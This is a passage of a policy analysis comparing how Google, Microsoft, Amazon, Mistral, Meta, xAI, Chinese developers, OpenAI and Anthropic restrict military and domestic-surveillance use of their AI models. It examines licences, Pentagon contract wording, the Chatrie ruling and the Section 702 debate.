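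The protests may have mattered more to the Pentagon than to Google. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might pull out again. Resignations have continued since the deal. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, left in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Neither the letter nor the resignations are known to have changed the agreement.

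### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon were also part of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Nolan reports that they accepted terms similar to Google's, but while Google's wording leaked, theirs is not public. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). She is a fierce critic of the administration's military policy, but the Pentagon's announcement supports her complaint.

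Readers cannot tell how far either company's general rules apply to the Pentagon without seeing the contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions to their public policies for government customers, so a ban in a cloud company's code of conduct would not by itself prove that a classified customer had to follow it.

Cloud companies sell other developers' models as well as their own. An agency that gets Claude through Amazon is normally under Anthropic's rules as well as Amazon's. When an agency rents servers and runs an open-weight model on them, the developer usually can't see how the model is used, so the cloud contract may be the only restriction that any company can enforce. A promise about all use of the cloud would cover this second case, unlike one about "our models". Google's reported clause concerns its own AI system, so it probably would not stop the Pentagon from running another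 developer's model on Google's servers for the purposes the clause covers.

Civilian agencies also matter, especially for domestic surveillance. Turner, who began campaigning inside Google over its cloud sales to immigration enforcement agencies, says Microsoft and Amazon are more involved with the Department of Homeland Security than Google is. Any limits in the Pentagon agreements would not restrict that department.

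Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute. Google did not, although Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, signed one in a personal capacity. Opposing the punishment of another supplier took some courage, because Microsoft does so much business with the government. But the brief does not commit Microsoft to impose Anthropic's two exclusions on its own customers.

### The case for general commitments

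Google's 2018 list shows how quickly specific rules can become outdated. Google wrote it with purpose-built products in mind, such as software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Eight years later, translators and targeting officers can use the same Gemini model, and reviewing each project can distinguish these uses better than a ban based on "principal purpose".

Such a review can also lead to a refusal. In February 2026, Google withdrew after an internal ethics review from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. The project had an obvious link to weapons, but Google had dropped its weapons ban a year earlier, and no public list of prohibited uses required it to withdraw. The withdrawal is therefore decent evidence that Google's balancing test affects which projects it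 accepts.

General commitments also leave elected governments more say over how models are used. A cloud company serves thousands of public bodies, and if it wrote detailed rules for each, it would be making a good deal of public policy. Officials who resented Anthropic's two exclusions would presumably resent a long list from Amazon even more.

Google's review worked on the drone challenge because Google knew what the project was. But under the classified agreement, the Pentagon does not have to describe each use, and Turner asks how Google can weigh the benefits and harms of purposes it will never learn about. Google could answer that it weighed the agreement as a whole, and that most military work is as ordinary as logistics and translation. That is a reasonable way to judge a large contract, but it means Google reviews the contract only once, before anyone has used the model.

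### What a reader could hold them to

Google's current principles commit it to weighing benefits against risks and to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. An outsider who learned of a plainly unlawful use of Gemini could fairly say that Google had broken the second commitment. It would be much harder to show that Google had broken the first, because Google does not have to publish how it weighed the benefits and risks, and it could defend almost any decision by claiming that the benefits were larger.

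The most specific promise on record dates from 2018, when DeepMind, as an organisation, signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Dean also signed it. Unlike Google's principles, the pledge has no balancing test and no exception for democracies.

Turner thinks the Gemini agreement looks a lot like support for autonomous weapons, since DeepMind builds the model and the military wants such weapons. A signatory could reply that selling a general model without a binding restriction is different from helping to build a weapon. The anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on a device like a drone, so the agreement may not yet have contributed to an autonomous weapon. This second defence will weaken as models improve, and Google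 can't be sure it still holds without knowing what the Pentagon is doing with Gemini. Dean left Google in August 2026, though nothing public connects his departure with the agreement.

To make a useful commitment, Microsoft and Amazon would have to specify whether it still applies under a government contract and whether it covers other developers' models on their servers. A cloud company can act on its general terms, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of its services and cut off some of those services. But Microsoft first had to learn about the use, which is much harder on a classified network.

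## Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers: use left to the customer or the state

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). He said a defence ministry had "considerably more legitimacy" to make those choices than a company supplying one technology. Microsoft took almost the opposite view when it cut off some of the Israeli military's services, treating a customer's conduct as partly its own concern.

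Meta, xAI and the large Chinese developers also let the customer or the state decide on most military uses, though they came to this position in different ways and have said less about why.

### The argument from legitimacy

Mensch's point about legitimacy resembles the democratic argument the Pentagon made against Anthropic. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but they have no such power over Mistral. If the company forbade a lawful mission, it would be overruling the government they elected.

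Soldiers also know more about the situation than the supplier, who sees at most some of the text going into a model. A commander knows the target, the rules of engagement and what will happen if nobody fires. A supplier's rule might even forbid the safer course, for example by keeping a model out of a missile defence system that must react faster than a person can.

European governments also have reason to want a supplier like this because anyone who can put pressure on a developer can use it to pressure an army that needs the developer's permission. Mensch promises his customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation", which a company that forbids some uses cannot fully offer.

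Mensch's argument from competition is less convincing. The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Pope Leo had called for traceable decisions, meaningful human control over lethal action and international rules to slow the arms race. According to RTÉ (2026), Mensch answered that Europe needed its own tools because its rivals and adversaries already used AI. That is a good reason for Europe to have military AI, but it doesn't answer most of what the Pope asked for. An army can match its adversaries' models and still keep a person in control of lethal action and a record of who decided what.

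Mensch also concedes that Mistral is responsible for choosing "who we work with". A company can't choose its customers responsibly without considering what they are likely to do, so refusing to sell to a military junta is a judgement about use. Mistral makes that judgement once per customer and has named no criteria for it, whereas Anthropic also makes it for particular uses. AFP lists active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. One party has governed Singapore since independence, so the argument from voters' control is weaker there than in Luxembourg, but nobody outside Mistral knows whether the company considered that.

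The argument from knowledge also has limits. Soldiers know the battlefield, but the developer often knows more about how its model fails. A ministry can have the right to decide whether to fire without knowing how often the model mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons rested mostly on this kind of knowledge.

### Mistral's defence work and the reach of its policy

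Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue. The largest known contract is a three-year framework agreement that the French armed forces ministry awarded in December 2025. Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reports that the agreement covers models, assistants and document processing, often on the ministry's premises, and that its aims include faster staff work and faster operational decisions. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, leads the project. France has favoured Mistral's models over those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

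Mensch described Mistral's agent software as useful in a headquarters and for "tactical coordination questions on the battlefield". AFP added that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones and other weapons. A five-year partnership with Airbus (2026) includes military aerospace and covers work from initial design to "on-board capabilities". France failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the bid looked too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

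Mistral's usage policy gives no indication of any of this. The November 2025 version forbids users from generating content related to "weapons development, military and warfare". ConductAtlas recorded that the clause was still there in May 2026. The June revision changed a product name and the procedure for reporting violations, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), and the September revision only reorganised the page.

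However, the policy covers only products that run on Mistral's own platform. It excludes Mistral's open-source models and products that run on a customer's or partner's servers. A French officer who asked the public chatbot to summarise a war game would arguably break the rules, but could use the same model on the ministry's servers to plan a real attack. Mistral therefore doesn't need government exceptions like Anthropic's. Armed forces usually want sensitive work done on private servers, so the exclusion removes the ban for most of the customers it would have affected.

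Mistral AI (2026) has separate standard terms for use on customers' own servers. Mistral may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice. Customers whose subscriptions limit the number of seats, pages or machines must report their usage every quarter. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral can charge extra fees or require the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. These checks seem better suited to detecting unpaid licences than unlawful strikes. The terms invoke the usage policy only for audio products, mainly because of voice cloning. France's negotiated terms may be stricter, but they are not public.

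Mistral's models may still carry some restrictions when used outside its platform. ConductAtlas's analysis of the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 refers to a prohibition on weapons development. Model cards are the technical descriptions that accompany releases. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that they are not enforceable contracts and that licences seldom refer to them.

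### Meta's ban and its exceptions

Meta began with a ban that covered downloaded models. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses, as does the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users of the model to follow the policy, so a breach of the policy also breaches the licence.

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised. Three days later, Meta announced that US defence and security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

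When Meta announced the first exception, it wrote that countries should use AI for national security ethically, responsibly and in line with international law. It cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement led by the United States. These principles add little to those countries' existing obligations, because the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians whatever software an army uses. States have not agreed on a treaty specifically about autonomous weapons. Meta didn't name any use it would refuse to an approved government or say it would withdraw permission after a violation.

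Meta publicly bans military use of its models, with exceptions for a list of approved countries. Other agencies can ask Meta for permission by email, and it considers requests "on a case-by-case basis", according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which gives no criteria.

In May 2025 Meta also announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to build headsets for soldiers. It still bars outside developers who build for its AI glasses from facilitating "military, warfare, or espionage activities".

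### The Muse models

Meta replaced Llama with a family called Muse in 2026, and the old ban has not carried over to all of it.

| Model or service | How customers get it | What Meta has said about permitted use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Download | Military ban, with exceptions for the United States and its allies |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Download | Apache 2.0 licence, with no military ban |
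| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Download or outside hosts | New Muse Model License, announced as having "limited commercial terms" |
| Meta Model API | Meta's servers | A separate acceptable use policy applies |

The clearest change is Muse Glimmer, which Meta released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits use for any purpose. The model card for one version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists as out of scope only uses that break the licence or the law, including trade law. The card links to a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to follow it. An army that was never on Meta's list of approved allies could therefore use the model without breaching its licence, though export controls and sanctions might still apply.

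Muse Glimmer is also small enough to run on a consumer graphics card without a network connection, which suits it to devices in the field. OpenAI said it would not let its models run on such devices under its February contract. Muse Glimmer is much weaker than the best models, but an army may not need the best model to interpret a camera image or turn a written order into commands for a machine.

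Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training and the licence's commercial terms but doesn't mention armed forces, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the new licence keeps the Llama ban. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, citing security and performance. Keeping the weights lets Meta refuse a customer later.

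Even then, Meta may not see how customers use its models. Its API terms, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded them in August, let it process customers' content to detect violations. But according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta doesn't receive that content when a customer uses the models through another company's hosted platform.

### Why a licence on downloaded weights is hard to enforce

Meta says it cannot access the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless somebody sends or publishes them. The ChatBIT researchers revealed their use of Llama by publishing a paper, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to do. The number of copies makes military use even harder to detect. Users downloaded one version of Muse Glimmer about 137,000 times in one month.

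A developer that did hear of a breach would have to prove that the model was its own. A user can retrain a model, merge it with another or use its answers to train a new one. Tests can sometimes detect a shared origin, but only if the developer can query the suspect model or inspect its weights, and an army won't allow either.

Developers also have weak remedies when a user breaks the licence. A Chinese military institute has little reason to fear a Californian company's lawsuit. In the United States, a copyright owner can sue the federal government only for money, in one specialised court, and cannot get an order to stop the use. Courts have not settled how far, if at all, copyright protects model weights. Ending a licence doesn't delete the copy a user has downloaded, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can close an account in minutes.

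Even so, a licence can restrain customers who care about staying within the law. Meta's 2024 exception mattered because a contractor like Lockheed Martin has compliance lawyers, government contracts to protect and good reason to want written permission. The ban was most likely to stop American and allied contractors and least likely to stop the Chinese army, so Meta's decision to lift it for the contractors is easier to understand. The case for dropping the ban altogether is weaker, because a licence without one gives a developer no grounds to object even when a newspaper exposes the use.

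### xAI's government products

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his company SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has published less than any other American developer discussed here. In July 2025, alongside its Pentagon award, it launched Grok for Government, a set of products that would include custom national-security models and versions for classified settings. In February 2026 Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. None of this came with a public list of uses that xAI would refuse.

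xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy applies to users in general. It requires them to obey the law and forbids them to develop weapons of mass destruction or to "critically harm" human life. Read literally, the ban on critical harm would forbid helping with any air strike, which xAI presumably does not intend, since it sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI address the same conflict by saying they make exceptions for governments. xAI has offered no comparable explanation and does not appear to have published any limits written for military customers.

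Musk personally signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as did DeepMind. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in the Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge, from which Google withdrew. Musk's signature doesn't bind his companies, and a drone swarm need not select its own targets. But without a published position, outsiders have nothing more recent than the pledge to compare with the work.

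### Chinese terms, American allegations and company replies

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai both once banned military use. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction, and it then moved V3 to the same licence. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, barred commercial, military and illegal uses of its early ChatGLM-6B model but has released later models, such as GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

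These changes don't show that any of the companies decided to seek military users. Standard licences don't let a developer exclude one field of work, and they are popular because businesses already understand them. DeepSeek and Z.ai probably wanted more people to use their models, and the military bans disappeared along with the other restrictions. Meta made a similar tradeoff between restrictions and wider use with Muse Glimmer.

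The US government alleges much closer ties, with varying support:

- **Z.ai:** In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, saying that its research advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.
- **DeepSeek:** In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that the company willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that military procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.
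- **Alibaba:** In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that the company helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false, and the newspaper could not verify them.

The department that listed Z.ai took a formal action it has to defend, but it published little of its evidence. The allegation against Alibaba rests on a leaked memo. The procurement records are more concrete and are decent evidence that Chinese military bodies want DeepSeek's models. They don't show that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download the weights. If use alone proved help, ChatBIT would make Meta a supplier to the Chinese army. The official's claim of willing support would need evidence that DeepSeek provided more than the weights, such as engineers, custom training or user data. DeepSeek's silence isn't evidence of this, though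 if it had published a position on military use, it could have cited it in response.

China appears to have no public rule on what a developer may supply, or refuse to supply, to the military. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public. In a 2021 position paper for a UN weapons conference, the Chinese government urged states to keep weapons under human control and set no duties for companies. But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a promise by DeepSeek to refuse an intelligence agency would offer little assurance, even if the company meant it.

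Mensch's argument for deferring to the government depends on voters being able to remove it. China's army answers to the Communist Party, so Alibaba and DeepSeek can't make that argument. Their models may still end up under much the same arrangement as Mistral's, in which the state decides how the models are used and the developer publishes no limits.

### What the public still isn't told

If Mensch is right that the French ministry should decide, the public still needs to know roughly what it decided, because part of the ministry's legitimacy comes from the public's ability to judge its decisions. Tech Newsday reports that the French agreement extends to the CEA, the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads. The CEA also does a lot of civilian research, and the reported terms don't specify which parts of it may use Mistral's models, or for what.

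The armed drone boat discussed earlier would raise the same difficulty. If the French navy ran a small Mistral model on board to choose targets, Mistral's public usage policy would not apply, and its standard terms for customer-run systems would not require the navy to report the purpose. Voters could not hold a minister responsible for a decision they had never heard of, even though the navy may well be the right body to make it.

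Mistral could publish whether it sells models for selecting targets, whether it adapts them for weapons, and what testing it does before delivery, without naming the ships, units or operations involved. This would not require it to claim a veto over its customers. A ministry might have good reasons to forbid even these disclosures, but it would then owe the public an explanation. So far Mensch has explained why he thinks customers should decide how to use the models, but Mistral has not said which of these uses its products already support.

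## Whether a promise to obey the law limits domestic surveillance

A company that leaves military use to the customer, as Mistral does, relies on the law to prevent abuses. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they won't support mass domestic surveillance, but they disagree about how much of it American law already prevents. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, Amodei told CBS News that the government could legally buy commercial datasets and analyse them with AI, which "was just never useful before the era of AI".

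OpenAI took nearly the opposite view when it announced its Pentagon contract on February 28, 2026. It wrote that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it, and that the contract explicitly excludes it from lawful uses. If OpenAI is right, Anthropic gave up its largest military customer partly over a limit that already existed.

### What the cited laws cover

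The contract extract names several laws and orders that the Pentagon must follow when it uses the model. The main ones are:

- The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. Officials normally need a judge's warrant to search a person's home or papers.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which generally requires an order from a special court before an intelligence agency wiretaps someone inside the United States. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each person.
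- Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It governs intelligence gathering that FISA doesn't cover, much of it overseas, and makes agencies follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they handle information about Americans.
- The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it.

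None of these clearly forbids an agency from buying data. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who willingly shares information with a business usually can't object when the government gets it from that business. FISA mostly regulates interception and orders to companies, so it generally doesn't cover voluntary sales. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence staff treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

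Location records are the main exception. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of a customer's movements. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery in Virginia, police had used a warrant to make Google hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union, and eventually got the names of three users. Six of the nine justices held that acquiring this data was a Fourth Amendment search. Crocker and Lynch (2026) stress in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* that even short-term tracking now counts as a search. According to SC Media's *Supreme Court limits geofence search warrants, bolsters privacy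 rights* (2026), the third-party doctrine no longer covers the location history that phone services collect.

*Chatrie* weakens but doesn't refute Amodei's February claim about records of people's movements. The police in that case compelled Google to produce the data, and a government lawyer could argue that an agency is not searching anyone when it buys what an advertiser could buy. The better argument is probably that the records reveal just as much whether an agency demands them or pays for them, but no court has to rule on it until somebody brings a case. The ruling barely affects Amodei's other examples, purchased records of web browsing and associations.

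The law has a second gap, for data that agencies pick up while looking for something else. Astral Codex Ten's contributors say, roughly, that an agency may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep those it obtains "incidentally" and then run targeted searches on them. Agencies can collect a lot of data this way. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, and Americans' messages to any of them can end up in the database.

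Rules can restrain this kind of searching. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. OpenAI can fairly cite both as evidence that surveillance law works.

But officials and the public may not mean the same thing by "surveillance". Astral Codex Ten's contributors say the government counts data as "collected" only when someone queries a database for it, which is how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. If Pentagon officials used "mass domestic surveillance" in a similarly narrow sense when they assured OpenAI that it was illegal, they could have been sincere, and much of what the public would call surveillance could still be legal.

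### The February clause

Under the text OpenAI published on February 28, the model "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This is followed by "as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" refers to the laws and orders above.

Almost every term in this clause leaves room for the use Amodei described. Monitoring is arguably not "unconstrained" if a supervisor must approve it or the data must be deleted by a deadline. Records that anyone can buy may not be "private". The closing phrase is awkwardly worded, but it probably means that the cited laws determine which monitoring is allowed. If so, the clause adds nothing to those laws. The next sentence, on domestic law enforcement, has the same weakness because it bars such work "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law".

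Astral Codex Ten described a hypothetical agency that buys a large store of messages and has a model give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. It found nothing in the contract to prevent this, which seems to be a correct reading of the February text.

### The March additions

On March 2 OpenAI announced two more sentences, which answer much of this criticism. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

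OpenAI's new March wording explicitly covers purchased data, and the Pentagon would find it hard to argue later that it had understood the wording differently. The wording also drops the word "unconstrained" and doesn't use "mass", so as written it protects even a single American. Anthropic's exclusion covers only mass surveillance, so OpenAI's wording is stricter in this respect.

Read literally, the surveillance ban would stop military investigators from using the model to watch an American soldier suspected of spying, even with a court order. The Pentagon probably didn't intend that. Its lawyers could argue that the opening words of the first sentence, "Consistent with applicable laws", permit any surveillance the law allows. OpenAI would presumably reply that the phrase only explains why the ban exists. The extract doesn't settle which reading is correct, and if the Pentagon's is, much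 of the improvement disappears.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" have an innocent purpose, since a model that reads foreign intelligence reports will come across Americans' names and no supplier could promise otherwise. But they also allow incidental surveillance. Suppose a command buys phone records from both sides of the Mexican border to follow foreign smugglers, and a third of the phones belong to Americans. The command could say that it never intended to monitor them. When OpenAI summarized the change, it left out "intentionally" and said that its tools would not be used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons.

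"U.S. persons" is a legal term for citizens, permanent residents, and most American companies and associations. It leaves out the Brazilian student in Ohio mentioned earlier, along with tourists and most people on work visas. Adding "nationals" brings in only a small group, mainly people from American Samoa. OpenAI's July principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the student.

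### Leaving out the intelligence agencies

Under the March announcement, the department's intelligence agencies, of which Astral Codex Ten counts nine, also need a new agreement before they can use the service. These agencies hold much of the government's intercepted material and have the most reason to combine it with purchased records, so keeping the model from them probably does more to prevent mass surveillance in the near term than any qualifying word in the contract.

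OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies limits who gets the service but not how it may be used. The military's regional commands have their own intelligence staffs, and it is unclear whether OpenAI counts those as intelligence agencies. The published wording also doesn't cover whether a command could pass the model's results to the NSA. OpenAI says the department affirmed the exclusion but hasn't published a clause that contains it.

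The next agreement could have weaker terms. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, gave his own views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on the blog Windows on Theory. He wrote that the company's leaders had committed to announcing it publicly if they began working with these agencies. He also noted that the contract has nothing to do with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or its immigration enforcement agency. Some of these are more likely than the Army to act on a profile of someone living in the United States.

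### A million phones

Suppose an Army command buys, without a warrant, a year of location records for a million phones in the United States. To look for people who might threaten a military base, it asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and whom they meet.

| Text | Would it stop the profiling? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All lawful purposes", with no other limit | Probably not, unless a court applies *Chatrie* to purchases | An agency may generally buy what is on sale |
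| Anthropic's named exclusion | Yes | Amodei gave purchased records of movements as an example |
| Anthropic's public usage policy, November 2026 | Yes, unless a government exception applies | It bans tracking people by location without consent |
| OpenAI's clause of February 28 | Probably not | The monitoring is lawful and has some constraints |
| OpenAI's additions of March 2 | Yes for U.S. persons, if "consistent with applicable laws" creates no exception | The tracking is deliberate and uses purchased data |
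| OpenAI's July principles | Unclear | It depends on "unauthorized or unconstrained" |
| Google's reported terms | Probably not | "Should not" may create no duty |

Meta, xAI and Mistral have published nothing for government customers that clearly forbids the profiling. Microsoft's and Amazon's terms for classified work aren't public.

The July principles are of limited help here. OpenAI says it does not support "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", and "analysis" covers data the agency already has. But if the command's lawyers approve the project and set a date for deleting the files, the analysis may count as both authorised and constrained. OpenAI also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits "to disadvantage them". A model that records which mosque somebody attends has inferred a sensitive trait, but that person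 is not disadvantaged until someone acts on the profile.

The March ban still applies to the Pentagon, so this vagueness matters most for other customers. For a civilian agency with a separate contract, the only limits might be the principles and whatever terms it had negotiated.

The command might also object that its records contain device numbers, not names. That defence is weak under the March wording, because "identifiable" information surely includes records of a phone that spends every night at the same house. Barak cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified people from supposedly anonymous text on a large scale.

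Anthropic's text is the clearest in this case but is less clear in smaller ones. Because the text doesn't define "mass", a command that bought records for 500 phones around one base could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. OpenAI's March wording sets no minimum scale.

### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI claims that later rule changes can't loosen the contract. In support, Katrina Mulligan said the company intended lawful use to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

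The executive branch can change some of the cited rules on its own. A president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, and the Pentagon can revise its own directives. Congress would have to amend FISA or the Posse Comitatus Act, and the courts interpret the Fourth Amendment. If the contract follows the executive branch's rules as they change, the government can unilaterally loosen the limits it agreed to.

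Astral Codex Ten's contributors call OpenAI's reading "highly non-standard", and a national security lawyer they consulted agreed. The clause that permits using the model for "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify a date, and they don't think later clauses automatically override it.

OpenAI's published sentences on surveillance mostly support the critics. Lawyers who want to freeze a law usually write "as in effect on" a given date, and the extract includes such a date only for the weapons directive. The "1978" in FISA's name is the year Congress passed it. Nobody would take it to mean the 1978 text, because that would leave out Section 702.

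The law has changed since the signing. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, and the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29. OpenAI can't want a contract that ignores *Chatrie*, so its claim is best read as setting a minimum, where the Pentagon must obey current law and also may not fall below the standards of February 2026. That would be a valuable protection, but none of the published sentences on surveillance contains it. Either OpenAI was describing a clause it hasn't released, or it was relying on its own understanding of the clauses it has released.

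The March ban is less exposed to this problem because it forbids surveillance directly. But the extract doesn't define "surveillance", and the definition may end up coming from the department's manuals. If the department revised a manual so that a model's analysis of purchased records didn't count as surveillance until a person read the result, the ban would cover much less without any change to the contract.

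### The case for looking past the wording

Barak thinks people have focused too much on the "legalese". He thinks the contract matters as a shared understanding of what the models will and won't do, and that the real test is whether OpenAI can build safeguards and monitoring that work. He argues that the safeguards don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance is by nature large in scale. Even a filter that caught only one in a hundred requests to profile a phone's owner would be triggered about 10,000 times by a job covering a million phones.

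A filter, however, can only stop misuse that it can detect from its input. The Army's records could show a model that a phone was in Ohio, but not whether its owner was a U.S. person, whether a judge had approved the search, or why the command wanted the profile. Barak himself raises a similar difficulty when he imagines well-behaved AI agents replacing the staff of the tax authority, with no way to detect that the authority's leaders had picked the people to audit for political reasons.

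Someone also has to decide what happens after the filter catches something. If the Pentagon's lawyers think the profiling is lawful and OpenAI's lawyers think the contract forbids it, they have no shared understanding to rely on and will go back to the contract's wording. Barak is right that good wording would achieve little on a classified network without working safeguards. But the safeguards can't replace the wording, because OpenAI's engineers need an agreed limit to build them around.

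Mulligan made a different argument, which The Decoder describes and rejects. She said critics can't both distrust the government to interpret laws and contracts and believe that Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have held. Her point is fair if the government acts in bad faith, since it could then ignore an explicit exclusion as easily as a vague one. It is weaker in the more ordinary case, where officials want to follow the rules but their lawyers choose the most permissive reading available, because an explicit exclusion leaves those lawyers fewer readings to choose from.

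Mulligan's own company seems to have accepted this, since it went back to the Pentagon within days to add language about purchased data to the contract.

### People outside the United States

None of the main Pentagon limits protects people abroad. According to Astral Codex Ten's contributors, US law allows both mass and targeted surveillance of foreigners in their own countries. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and OpenAI's contract protects only U.S. persons and nationals. Under OpenAI's July principles, a Japanese agency should not carry out unconstrained profiling of a million phone users in Osaka, but the ban on mass domestic surveillance would not apply if an American agency profiled the same people.

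Barak acknowledges that the contract doesn't rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries. He worries about this somewhat less while the intelligence agencies are excluded, and he considers a government's spying on its own people inherently worse because of the power it has over them. That is true for most people, but less so for someone who lives where American forces are fighting, since a profile of them could help put them on a target list.

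### What would settle the disagreement

The full contract would do the most to clarify OpenAI's position. Astral Codex Ten's contributors listed questions that journalists and lawmakers should ask, including who decides whether a use is unlawful and what OpenAI can do if it disagrees with the department. The released extracts include a general right to terminate but otherwise leave both questions open. Public records requests have not resolved them so far. When OpenAI disputed one of the documents from The Intercept's lawsuit, a Pentagon official told Biddle that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released documents and the signed contract.

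A court could decide whether *Chatrie* applies to purchased data only if someone with the right to sue brought a case. Okello Chatrie could challenge the search because prosecutors charged him after using the data. A person profiled in a military database may never find out, and courts have generally declined to hear challenges to foreign intelligence surveillance from people who can't show that it affected them.

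A statute would do more to limit domestic surveillance than either, because it could bind every agency and cover every supplier's models, including those supplied under secret contracts. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have restricted government purchases of Americans' data, but it never became law.

The fight over Section 702 has revived the issue. The House failed to pass a short-term extension on June 11 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the authority expired the next day. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence community. Agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, under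 a certification that the surveillance court approved before the lapse.

The administration wants Congress to restore Section 702, and so do the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner. Some lawmakers hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, writes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program instead. Senator Ron Wyden, who has held up renewal, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

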